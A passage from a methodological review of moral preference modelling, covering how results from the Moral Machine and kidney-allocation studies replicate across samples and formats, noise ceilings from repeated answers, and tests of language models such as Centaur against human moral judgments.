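| Imagining being the passenger instead of the pedestrian | 2.87 | 1.05 |

Switching roles affected the choice more than adding a second passenger. A team that compared a survey asking people to imagine being passengers with one asking people to imagine being pedestrians could easily mistake the effect of role for a deep moral disagreement between the two samples. The child's weight was about half that of a second passenger. The third and fourth passengers added only about 0.36 each, so a model with a fixed weight per person would fit these answers poorly, as it did the German drivers' choices.

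Two results from the American studies seem to contradict the Danish ones, but neither is good evidence of a difference between Americans and Danes. In one online study, participants were less likely to kill a pedestrian who crossed on red, with an odds ratio of 0.61. Frank and colleagues then noticed that participants might have thought the traffic light in the picture applied to the car. In Denmark they added a green light for the car, and the effect reversed. Without that correction, readers could have mistaken the effect of a faulty picture for a cultural difference.

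The other contradiction concerns children. Frank and colleagues compared two online studies, one with two adult passengers and one with an adult and a child, and concluded that the child made no difference. They report an odds ratio of 1.06, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.20. That interval looks too narrow, because comparing 594 people should give one nearly three times as wide. Averaged across the six conditions, the share who chose to kill the pedestrian rose from 35% to 41% when a child was in the car. The standard error of that difference is about four points, so the result is compatible both with no effect and with the effect found in the Danish study. The two online studies also had different participants, whereas each Danish participant judged dilemmas with and without children.

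### Asking students and a panel the same questions

A series of German experiments more cleanly separates differences between people from differences in method. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021), participants again took the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. One experiment set a single passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and another set a single pedestrian against one to ten passengers. Mayer and colleagues ran each experiment on students, then repeated it with the same materials and procedure on members of an online research panel.

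The students were about 24 years old on average, and three quarters of them were women. The panel members averaged almost 50, slightly more than half were men, and they had more driving experience. The main results repeated despite these differences. In all four experiments, people were more willing to protect whichever party they imagined being, and more willing to sacrifice one person as the other group grew. The gap between imagined passengers and imagined pedestrians was also similar in the two samples. On an effect-size measure for which 0.1 is small, it was 0.26 for students and 0.23 for the panel when the number of pedestrians varied, and 0.22 and 0.26 when the number of passengers varied.

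The results for observers repeated less well. With several passengers in the car, student observers answered about midway between participants who imagined being passengers and those who imagined being pedestrians, but panel observers answered almost exactly like the passengers. When pedestrians outnumbered a single passenger, however, panel observers were closer to the pedestrians. They seem to have sided mainly with the larger group, which is also how Mayer and colleagues interpret the result, so the first finding doesn't show that older drivers identify with people in cars.

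Perhaps participants only claimed to be willing to sacrifice themselves because it sounds admirable. To find out, Mayer and colleagues asked 1,380 people whether a car should kill five passengers to save them as the only pedestrian. One group answered directly. The others saw this statement next to a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two. Nobody could infer an individual's view from that answer. But 15.8% of Germans are born in those months, so the researchers could estimate the share *s* who agreed with the sensitive statement:

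share who agree with both or neither = 0.158 × s + 0.842 × (1 − s)

The estimate was 40.1%, practically the same as the 41.0% who agreed when asked directly. So the majority for self-sacrifice probably didn't come from people wanting to look good, although people may still be wrong about what they would want in real danger.

### Countries and self-selected visitors

The Moral Machine put the same kinds of dilemma to people all over the world, so its country comparisons hold the method roughly constant, apart from translation into ten languages. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores that the project's public map gives for four countries:

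| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

These scores are easy to misread. Each one places a country between the weakest and the strongest of 117 countries:

score = (country's effect − smallest effect) / (largest effect − smallest effect)

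Japan's zero means that visitors from Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives, not that they had none. If the effects ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, Japan's would be 0.30 and the United States' about 0.50. Scores in different rows can't be compared either, so Japan's scores don't mean that status matters more there than the number of lives.

Something similar seems to have happened to the finding about age. Fleischfresser writes in *How morally egalitarian are we?* that a cluster of Asian countries preferred to save the old, and Frank and colleagues also describe the preference as reversed in Asian cultures. The original paper describes the preference for the young in the Eastern cluster as much weaker, not reversed.

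Even when read correctly, a country's score describes the people who chose to visit the website, not the whole population, so scores could differ between countries because different kinds of people visited. Suppose that in two countries people under 30 value a child's bonus at 0.8 of a person and older people value it at 0.4. If 80% of visitors from one country and 40% from the other are under 30, the averages will be 0.72 and 0.56, even though each age group gives the same value in both countries.

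Samples that resemble a national population are therefore valuable, but they are scarce. The closest check on the Moral Machine's main results is Bigman and Gray's two-option group, whose answers they say closely match the website's global effects. Self-selection among the website's visitors therefore probably doesn't explain the directions of those preferences, at least judging by Americans and Britons. The sizes don't match, however. The two-option group favored saving women by 87.7% to 12.3%, a gap of 75 percentage points, yet Awad and colleagues class this preference as one of the Moral Machine's weak ones. Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time, so people with a slight preference gave the same answer as people with a strong one.

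A representative survey of 1,317 people in Sweden found that the average respondent valued passengers and pedestrians equally when neither group was to blame. The German students mostly spared the pedestrian when one life was at stake on each side. Because the surveys also used different methods, this contrast can't establish that Swedes and Germans differ.

Smaller findings about how preferences differ between groups may be less reliable. On the Moral Machine, women favoured female characters much more strongly than men did. Sütfeld and colleagues found no such difference and suspect their student sample is the reason. But their second experiment had only 35 men, and its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

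### Which preferences held

The table compares three of the Moral Machine's findings across samples and formats. "Yes" means only that the preference had the same direction. People preferred to save more lives wherever researchers tested this, but they preferred to save people of higher status only when they had to choose a side. They preferred to spare the young in most formats, but support for this depended heavily on how researchers described the alternative.

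| Sample and format | Spare more | Spare the young | Spare higher status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine visitors, two options | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moral Machine visitors, sliders (Awad and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No, mostly equal |
| US and UK samples, two options (Bigman and Gray) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US and UK samples, "treat equally" allowed (Bigman and Gray) | Yes | No, 77% equal | No, mostly equal |
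| Online participants, impartial rule spelled out (Paulo and colleagues) | Not tested | Yes, 59% | No, 74% impartial |
| German drivers in a simulator | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| German students, text and rendered scenes (Sütfeld and colleagues) | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |
| US online participants, imagined roles (Frank and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear | Not tested |
| Danish laboratory participants, imagined roles (Frank and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
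| German students and panel, imagined roles (Mayer and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

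## Allowing for people who change their answers

A model may predict a second dataset badly even if its scenarios, people and question format match those of the first, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. If someone saves the child today and the adult tomorrow, no fixed set of weights can predict both answers. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach given this inconsistency. A model with 80% accuracy has done very well if the ceiling is 82%, but much less well if it is 99%.

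To measure the ceiling, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again. Moral Machine visitors and the German drivers hardly ever faced the same dilemma twice, so we can't tell from either dataset how consistent they were.

### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions about which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants compared 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, the patients differed in decades of life gained, child dependents, drinking before diagnosis, and serious crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

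Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make the pairs harder to recognise. They meant three pairs to be controversial and three to be easy.

The analysis included only people who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 participants in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. People who answer that many questions about kidneys are probably more conscientious than the average website visitor, whose answers may be less stable.

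Stability here is the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their more common answer. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible value is 50%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on each of the easy pairs. The table shows stability for the controversial pairs.

| Controversial pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability | Mean time, usual answers | Mean time, other answers |
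|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 86% | 10.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Second | 53% | 86% | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| Third | 72% | 88% | 9.1 s | 12.4 s |

In the second of these pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life and patient B would gain 20. B could also work twice as many hours, but A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. A was underweight and B obese. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs. Stability was higher in the first study, at 90% to 95% on the pairs meant to be controversial, but only one of those pairs really divided the participants.

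Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, and leaving out quick answers did not raise average stability. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so they can rarely have noticed a slip.

The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features and still had a stability of 99%. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when the decision was closer. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers, used them to calculate a score for each patient, and found a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores.

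Part of that correlation may come from how the researchers fitted the weights. Repeated pairs made up a fifth of the questions in the second study, and the researchers included the answers to them in the fitting. Someone who wavers on a pair will therefore tend to get similar fitted scores for its two patients. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoided this problem by using only the non-repeated pairs to estimate how hard each repeated pair was for each person. Among the 404 people analysed, who had completed three to five sessions, stability was still lower on the harder pairs. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

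### Working out the noise ceiling

Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time. The best fixed prediction is always the usual answer, so no model can be right more than 86% of the time on average. Two of that person's own answers agree even less often, because both have to be usual or both unusual. If *s* is the stability and the answers are independent,

agreement = s² + (1 − s)²

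For a stability of 86%, this gives 0.74 + 0.02, or 76%. A good model can predict someone's next answer better than their previous answer does, because the previous answer may have been unusual for them.

The ceiling also depends on whether the model can make different predictions for different people. On the most divisive kidney pair, a model that predicts the same choice for everybody can't exceed 53%, while one that predicts each person's usual answer could reach 86%. In the second study, the ceiling for individual predictions is about 93% across all six repeated pairs, but 87% for the controversial pairs alone. A model tested on hard questions would therefore look worse than it is if compared with a ceiling measured on easy ones.

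Measured stability is somewhat too high when there are few repetitions. Someone with no preference who tosses a coin ten times will get the more common side 6.2 times on average, and so seem 62% stable. With only two tosses the figure is 75%. Agreement between pairs of answers doesn't have this bias, and a team that asks each question only twice can convert it into a ceiling:

ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

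The formula recovers the 86% from an agreement of 76%, but it is exact only if everyone is equally stable. If half the people always give the same answer and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time, average stability is still 86%, but agreement is 80% and the formula gives a ceiling of 89%. Participants in the second kidney study differed from one another about this much on the controversial pairs, so the formula may overstate their ceiling too.

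Once a team knows the ceilings, it can compare two datasets with different amounts of noise by calculating Liang's completeness, here the share of the possible improvement over a coin toss that a model achieves:

completeness = (accuracy − 50%) / (ceiling − 50%)

Suppose a model predicts 76% of choices in one survey and 70% in another. If the ceilings are 86% and 78%, the model's completeness is 72% in the first survey and 71% in the second. Almost all of the six-point drop in accuracy then comes from people answering less consistently in the second survey.

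A second survey needs only a few repeated questions to estimate how often people change their answers, as long as the repeats have the same mix of easy and hard cases as the rest. The original and repeated answers to a question should not be split between the training and test sets, because the model would then be tested on a question it has already seen.

### Models fitted to separate sessions

Repeating a question can show that a person's answers are unstable, but not whether the weights behind them are. Boerstler and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each session, using both logistic regression and random forests, and used each pair of models to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients. They also created an artificial respondent that follows a fixed list of rules. In the second study, this respondent gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. If the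 waiting times are equal, it compares the patients' elderly dependents, and so on through the features.

| Models compared | First study: random forest, logistic | Second study: random forest, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 81%, 85% | 80%, 83% |
| Two sets of answers from the artificial respondent | 88%, 90% | 89%, 89% |
| Two different people | 75%, 80% | 73%, 78% |

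The artificial respondent never changes its answers, but models fitted to different sessions with it still disagree on 10% to 12% of pairs. This happens because each session has different questions and only 60 answers, which leave the weights uncertain. For real people, the models agree on 80% to 85% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement could come from limited data rather than from people changing their answers.

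The remaining gap does not establish that participants changed how they decided between sessions, although Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that they did. Someone with fixed weights and noisy answers would also produce less similar models than someone who always follows the same rule. The artificial respondent's rule may also be unusually easy to learn, since waiting time alone settles about three quarters of randomly generated pairs. A better comparison would be an artificial respondent that has fixed weights on all the features and departs from its usual answer as often as real people do. If real people's models still agreed less than this respondent's, people's weights would probably have changed.

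The table also understates how distinctive people are. Models fitted to two sessions of the same person agree only about five to seven percentage points more often than models of two different people, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. But they fitted each model in the same-person comparison to a single session, and each model in the comparison between people to all of a person's sessions. Limited data therefore reduced agreement much more within a person than between people.

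The artificial respondent allows a rough correction. With random forests in the second study, limited data reduced its agreement from 100% to 89%, a loss of 23% of its margin above chance. The same proportional loss would reduce agreement between different people from 73% to about 68%. The difference between agreeing with oneself and agreeing with someone else would then be about 12 points instead of six.

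### Reversals in sacrificial dilemmas

People also change their minds about more familiar moral dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, most of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, a character can sacrifice one person to save five others, for example by making a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. Participants used a seven-point scale, with "Neither" in the middle, to rate whether the character should do it.

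The correlation between the two sets of ratings, called the test-retest reliability, was 0.66. By convention, psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate. On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other. This share ranged from 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs to 20% for the one about someone who diverts poisonous gas. Just over half of the participants reversed their judgment on at least one dilemma.

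This 14% is not comparable with the 14% instability in the kidney study, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted how often two answers disagreed, while Boerstler and colleagues counted how often an answer departed from the person's usual one. If we ignore the people who chose "Neither", a 14% disagreement rate implies a ceiling of about 92%, so judgments on the sacrificial dilemmas were more stable than choices on the controversial kidney pairs.

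Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about dilemmas and responses to the statements in two moral questionnaires were similarly stable on three measures, even though dilemmas are designed to be difficult. Replacing dilemmas with general moral statements in a survey would therefore probably not make people's answers more stable.

Some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to return for a third round. Of the 241 who gave usable answers, about 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. People who scored higher on tests of reflective or open-minded thinking were not consistently more likely to reverse.

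The researchers also conclude that changes generally did not last, because people who had reversed once were more likely to reverse again (odds ratio 4.9). This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If answers vary at random around a fixed preference, half of the people who reversed between the first two rounds should reverse again in the third, however noisy their answers are, because the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. If every change lasted, none of them would reverse again. Since 12% of all judgments reversed between the last two rounds, an odds ratio of 4.9 suggests that about a third of the earlier reversals were undone. This estimate is rough because the odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, but it is consistent with some real changes of mind.

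### Noise or preferences still forming

People who change their answers may have a fixed preference but sometimes depart from it because they are tired or distracted, or because the options are nearly equal. Or they may have had no preference beforehand and form one while they answer. Psychologists have found that people often form preferences as they make choices in unfamiliar situations, and deciding who should receive a kidney is unfamiliar to most people.

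Comparing answers over time can help to distinguish variation around a fixed preference from a change in the preference itself. If the preference is fixed, two answers a week apart should agree as often as two from the same session, and a model's accuracy should not depend on the age of its training data. If preferences change, agreement and accuracy should both decline with time.

Keswani and colleagues looked for such a decline in their larger kidney study. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their models were. For the 153 people who were less stable on both measures, a neural network trained on one session made more errors the more questions had passed since then, clearly so for three of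 the four training sessions. The decline was slow. For networks trained on the first session, the error rate rose by about three percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of questions. Some people's preferences may have shifted, but participants giving noisier answers as they got bored would have the same effect.

Over the sessions, even people with stable answers relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could come from fatigue, in which case modelers should ignore it, or from people working out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are the better guide. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people why they changed.

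Keswani and colleagues also found that a measure called model shift rose strongly from session to session among the least stable participants, which they interpret as large changes in the importance of the features. This result is less informative, because the measure adds up the squared changes since the first session and so can never fall. It would rise even for someone with fixed weights, because estimates from 60 answers differ from session to session.

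People may also change their answers because they are torn between priorities. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that one person can hold several priorities that don't reduce to a single score. Someone who must choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers may be torn, while someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag may not care. If both people answer at random, a Bradley–Terry model gives each person's two options equal utilities, so it can't distinguish being torn from not caring.

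Flanigan and Si also describe priorities that apply to a whole policy instead of a single case. If someone wants harm to fall evenly on different groups, the right answer to one dilemma depends on what happens in the others, and answers that look inconsistent may follow from a consistent principle. They propose letting people report that they are undecided. In their simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences accurately. A second survey that included this option could also show whether the people who change their answer to a question are the ones who call themselves undecided.

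### What instability does to learning

When people change their answers, this lowers the maximum accuracy a model can reach and makes the weights harder to estimate. The most informative questions are the close ones, which are also where people's answers are least stable. If it is already clear that someone would give a kidney to a patient who gains 20 years of life over one who gains five, asking again adds little, whereas a nearly equal pair helps locate the point at which the person switches.

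*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated respondents who answered up to 50 questions. It compared random questions with active learning, in which software uses the answers so far to choose the next question. One active learning method picked the pair closest to the current estimate of the switching point. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair whose answer should be most informative about the respondent's weights.

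The results depended heavily on the source of the noise. The Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning when the noise was added after the respondent had worked out the two utilities, which mainly affected close decisions. When the respondent's weights varied from question to question, active learning lost its advantage at almost every level of noise, and with enough noise no method learned well.

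The researchers also simulated respondents who changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some switched to using a single feature, some went from using one feature to using all of them, and some adopted entirely new weights. With five features and an early change, the Bayesian method usually recovered quickly. With ten features and a later change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they were still choosing questions to suit the old preferences.

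The simulations used artificial people with simple utility functions, so they don't show how often real surveys have this problem. They are still a reason for a team to choose its questions at random when checking someone else's weights. If one survey uses active learning and the other doesn't, the first will contain more close decisions, so its answers will look less consistent even if the same people take both.

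### What to expect from a replication

If people have fixed preferences but give noisy answers, a second survey should find the same trade-offs, apart from estimation error. More noise can shrink all the weights, but by the same proportion. More answers per person would bring the estimates closer to that person's true weights. Errors in predicting individual answers would count against the model only to the extent that its accuracy fell below the highest accuracy the noise allows.

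If people form their preferences while answering, the length of the survey affects its results. Suppose everybody starts by valuing a child's bonus at 0.8 of a person and moves steadily to 0.4 over the first 50 questions. A survey with 13 questions would find an average of about 0.75, and one with 100 questions would find 0.5. Both would be correct, and combining more answers wouldn't make them agree. A fair comparison would use answers from the same stage, such as the first 13 in both surveys. A team could also ask the same few questions at the beginning and end to see whether the answers move in a consistent direction, which random noise would not cause.

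Kim and colleagues tested their model by predicting each visitor's last five answers from the first eight. If visitors were still working out what they thought, some of the model's errors on the last five came from real changes of mind, and weights fitted to all 13 answers would mix earlier and later views.

Repeated sessions also provide a baseline for comparing methods. Suppose a team fits one model to a person's answers on a website and another to the same person's choices in a driving simulator, and the two models predict the same choice in 78% of dilemmas. If models fitted to two website sessions, with the same number of answers in each, match in only 80%, then nearly all of the disagreement would have appeared without the simulator. The 78% figure would then be weak evidence that the simulator changes people's moral preferences.

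## Testing language models fitted to human judgments on new moral data

The choice models described so far can only be tested on datasets that fit their feature maps. For example, weights for doctors and red lights can't predict judgments about who should get a kidney. A large language model takes a dilemma as ordinary text, so researchers can test it on dilemmas about car crashes, kidneys or life jackets without redefining any features.

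Some researchers fine-tune a language model on people's choices, which means training it further on them, and then check its predictions on moral data from elsewhere. This can show whether the learned preferences repeat on other datasets. Many other studies ask a general-purpose model the questions from a human dataset and compare its answers with people's. These studies can show how closely the model resembles people, but they can't test whether a fitted result repeats, because they don't fit the model to a particular set of moral choices.

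### Centaur's test on the Moral Machine

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to predict what people do in psychological experiments. They converted 160 experiments, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants, into text and called the collection Psych-101. Each text covers one participant's whole session. The training adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's 70 billion.

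Centaur had an average log loss of 0.44 on held-out participants from these experiments, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while Llama gave about 56% and the cognitive models about 57%.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on types of experiment not in Psych-101, including moral decisions from the Moral Machine. Centaur predicted these decisions significantly better than Llama did. The test statistic suggests that the comparison covered about 90,000 answers and that the improvement was roughly half a standard deviation. The improvement was 0.20 standard deviations for held-out participants in the Psych-101 experiments.

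A larger improvement may only mean that Llama had a worse starting point. Without fine-tuning, a language model may be far too confident about what people choose, and training on any noisy human data could correct that. A weighted sum of moral features would be a better comparison, since Agrawal and colleagues' 22-weight model predicts about 76% of held-out Moral Machine decisions. None of the 14 cognitive models that Binz and colleagues used as baselines was designed for moral dilemmas.

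Centaur probably did not train on moral dilemmas. The paper says that moral decision-making was not part of the training data "in any shape or form". The 2024 preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues' *Centaur*, lists 40 types of experiment in the training data, such as gambling, memory and categorisation tasks, and none is moral by name. However, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, a press release from Helmholtz Munich, the institute that led the project, lists moral dilemmas among the contents of Psych-101.

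If so, Centaur must have learned its moral preferences mostly from the text on which Meta trained Llama, and not from Psych-101, which taught it how people behave in experiments. The Moral Machine result is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning on other choices helps predict moral ones, but it does not show that preferences learned from one moral dataset repeat on another.

### What Centaur uses to make its predictions

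Critics argue that Centaur relies too little on the task itself. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* finds that much of its advantage comes from patterns in each participant's earlier choices. Centaur still beat specialised models when the researchers removed the task, but removing the earlier choices made it do worse than those models on some tasks.

Binz and colleagues had similarly found that Centaur's predictions were substantially better than the estimated noise ceiling in two of their experiments. This was possible because the ceiling was calculated as if each person's answers were independent, whereas Centaur could use a person's earlier answers to predict later ones. When they had Centaur predict each answer separately, it did about as well as the specialised models and reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling.

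A model can reasonably use a person's earlier choices, as Kim and colleagues did when they predicted a visitor's later answers from the earlier ones. But their model could account for those answers only through moral weights, while Centaur can also use habits such as pressing the same button repeatedly. Such a habit may improve predictions on one website without helping on another.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with a rule to always choose J, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it beat those models on two. Centaur did significantly worse after each change than with the original text, so the instructions affected its predictions.

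Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Their test with a misleading rule is weak evidence, because the text also showed the participant choosing letters other than the one the rule required, so a sensible observer would conclude that the participant wasn't following it. Their test with the instructions deleted is stronger evidence, although the cognitive models used for comparison were easy to beat. Each used one set of parameters for everybody, so unlike Centaur, it could not adapt to an individual.

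*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur has not faced severe tests, produces implausible behaviour under absurd instructions, and would not explain human thinking even if its predictions were right. Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), however, reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can generalise to people, based on tests against ten human experiments. This supports Centaur as a source of ideas about human choice, but not specifically about moral choice.

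### Thirty moral scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested Centaur on new human moral judgments. They took 30 short scenarios from earlier studies and reworded each slightly to change its meaning. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models, including Centaur, also rated the scenarios.

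| Model | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, much more than any of the models did. They rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81.

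The original scenarios test little more than whether a model can tell good acts from bad ones, so the correlations of 0.99 on them are less impressive than they look. People rated every act either −1.96 or lower, or 2.4 or higher. A model that gave one rating to all the good acts and another to all the bad ones would also have a correlation of about 0.99 with people's average ratings.

On the reworded scenarios, Centaur did no better than Llama. With only 30 scenarios, its correlation of 0.61 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, so the small gap between the two models could easily be chance. The test gives no sign that training on the ten million human choices in Psych-101 improved predictions of moral judgment. The Moral Machine result may differ because of the task, since Psych-101 consists largely of choices like the Moral Machine's, not ethical ratings.

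Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar wording rather than similar meaning. This fairly describes GPT-4o-mini's ratings, but all four models are now old, and three are small or were already dated in 2025. Stronger models may well distinguish shaving from shaming. The conclusion about Centaur is more durable because it concerns a particular published model, and anyone can run the same scenarios on its successors.

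### Training on moral judgments directly

Delphi is closer to the moral preference models in the earlier sections because Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 1.75 million crowdsourced moral judgments of everyday situations. In Schröder and colleagues' summary, Delphi substantially outperformed general models such as GPT-4 and generalised to complex moral contexts, but it also inherited biases and cultural limitations from its training data. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining such models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly.

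A model can correctly predict what one group of crowdworkers would say about situations they have not seen and still mispredict judgments from a new source, such as people elsewhere. To explain such a failure, researchers would need the comparisons described earlier, between groups of people and between question formats.

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to sort situations by the moral concern involved, such as fairness or authority. BERT learned the training examples but did much worse even on new situations from the same source. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples produced no improvement on one collection of situations and only a marginal one on another. Accuracy did keep rising on a different task, classifying text as positive or negative.

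Liu and colleagues argue that a model can classify a new moral situation only if it has trained on one with a similar meaning. For example, "kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "not telling my mom I smoke weed" both involve authority but have little else in common. Their explanation may be right, but disagreement among annotators could produce the same plateau in performance. Estimating the noise ceiling, which is the best score a model could reach given that disagreement, would help to separate the two explanations.

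### Matching directions and matching proportions

Studies of general-purpose models usually measure only how similar the models' answers are to people's. In one comparison, researchers gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to 52 language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* scores models on average effects, which is a lenient standard.

A model can match people's average effect without matching their choices in any single dilemma. Suppose 75% of people save the younger group in each of two dilemmas, which gives an effect of 50 percentage points (75% minus 25%). A model that always saves the younger group in one dilemma and does so half the time in the other has the same average effect, but its probability of saving the younger group is wrong by 25 points in both.

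Matching only the direction of people's preferences is weaker still. Suppose 60% of people choose the first option in one dilemma and 90% choose it in another, while a language model gives that option a probability of 99% in both. The model picks the majority side each time and predicts 75% of answers correctly, the most any model could achieve if it made the same prediction for everyone. But its average log loss is 1.16, worse than the 0.69 for a coin toss and the 0.50 for the true proportions.

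The model's answers also don't show how strong people's preferences are. Under the logistic formula, the human proportions correspond to utility differences of about 0.4 and 2.2, so the second preference is more than five times as strong as the first, whereas the model's two answers imply equally strong preferences. Adjusting the scale can make the model less confident but can't restore the difference between the dilemmas.

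In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 language models 302 dilemmas that an earlier study had designed to be ambiguous. In each, one of the two actions broke a moral rule such as "do not kill". The earlier study had found that models followed the rule close to 50% of the time on such dilemmas, but here 19 of the 22 usually followed it. Most developers' newer models did so more decisively than their older ones.

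Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas and sorted the dilemmas by whether people were mostly for breaking the rule, mostly against it, or split, with between 40% and 60% in favor. GPT-4o-mini's answers fell into the same category as people's in 65% of the dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did in 50%. These scores are modest for such broad categories, and they are imprecise because each dilemma changes a score by five percentage points.

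A model that matches the proportion of people who make each choice may still fail to predict how a change would affect that proportion. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned language models on related studies and on the pilot of a vaccination trial. The models predicted the share of people who got vaccinated to within sampling error in most groups of both trials examined. But their predictions of how much each intervention would change that share were no better than forecasts made without a model, because they had largely copied the pilot's results, including its chance errors.

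A model fitted to moral choices might correctly predict that about 60% of people save the child, yet miss how much that share falls when the child crosses on red. The trade-off between age and lawfulness depends on that change, so a test on a second dataset should check the model's predictions of both the change and the overall share.

### Answers that depend on the question

Both humans and language models change their answers when researchers add an option or change the wording. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) used 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions that represented different moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The researchers asked models whether they would take a single action, and also had them choose between two, three or all six.

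The models' preferences changed with the number of options. GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity when there were alternatives, but agreed with it comparatively often when it was the only option. Llama 3 70B often chose the action based on authority from a longer list, then rejected the same action when it was presented alone.

Jotautaitė and colleagues describe both results as inconsistency. GPT-4o's answers could be consistent, because an action can be acceptable without being the best of six. Llama's answers are harder to reconcile, though authority might sometimes have been the least bad option. Fitting weights to the single-action answers would produce a different ranking of moral concerns from fitting them to the six-way choices. Comparing either ranking with a human survey makes sense only if the people surveyed had the same options.

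Sauter and Schirmer tried to separate the effects of irrelevant changes to a dilemma from those of relevant ones. They asked each question in three formats, with the two actions in both orders, and repeated every combination ten times. Averaging the 60 answers removes much of the effect of phrasing. They then changed the dilemmas in ways that also affect people's judgments, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family.

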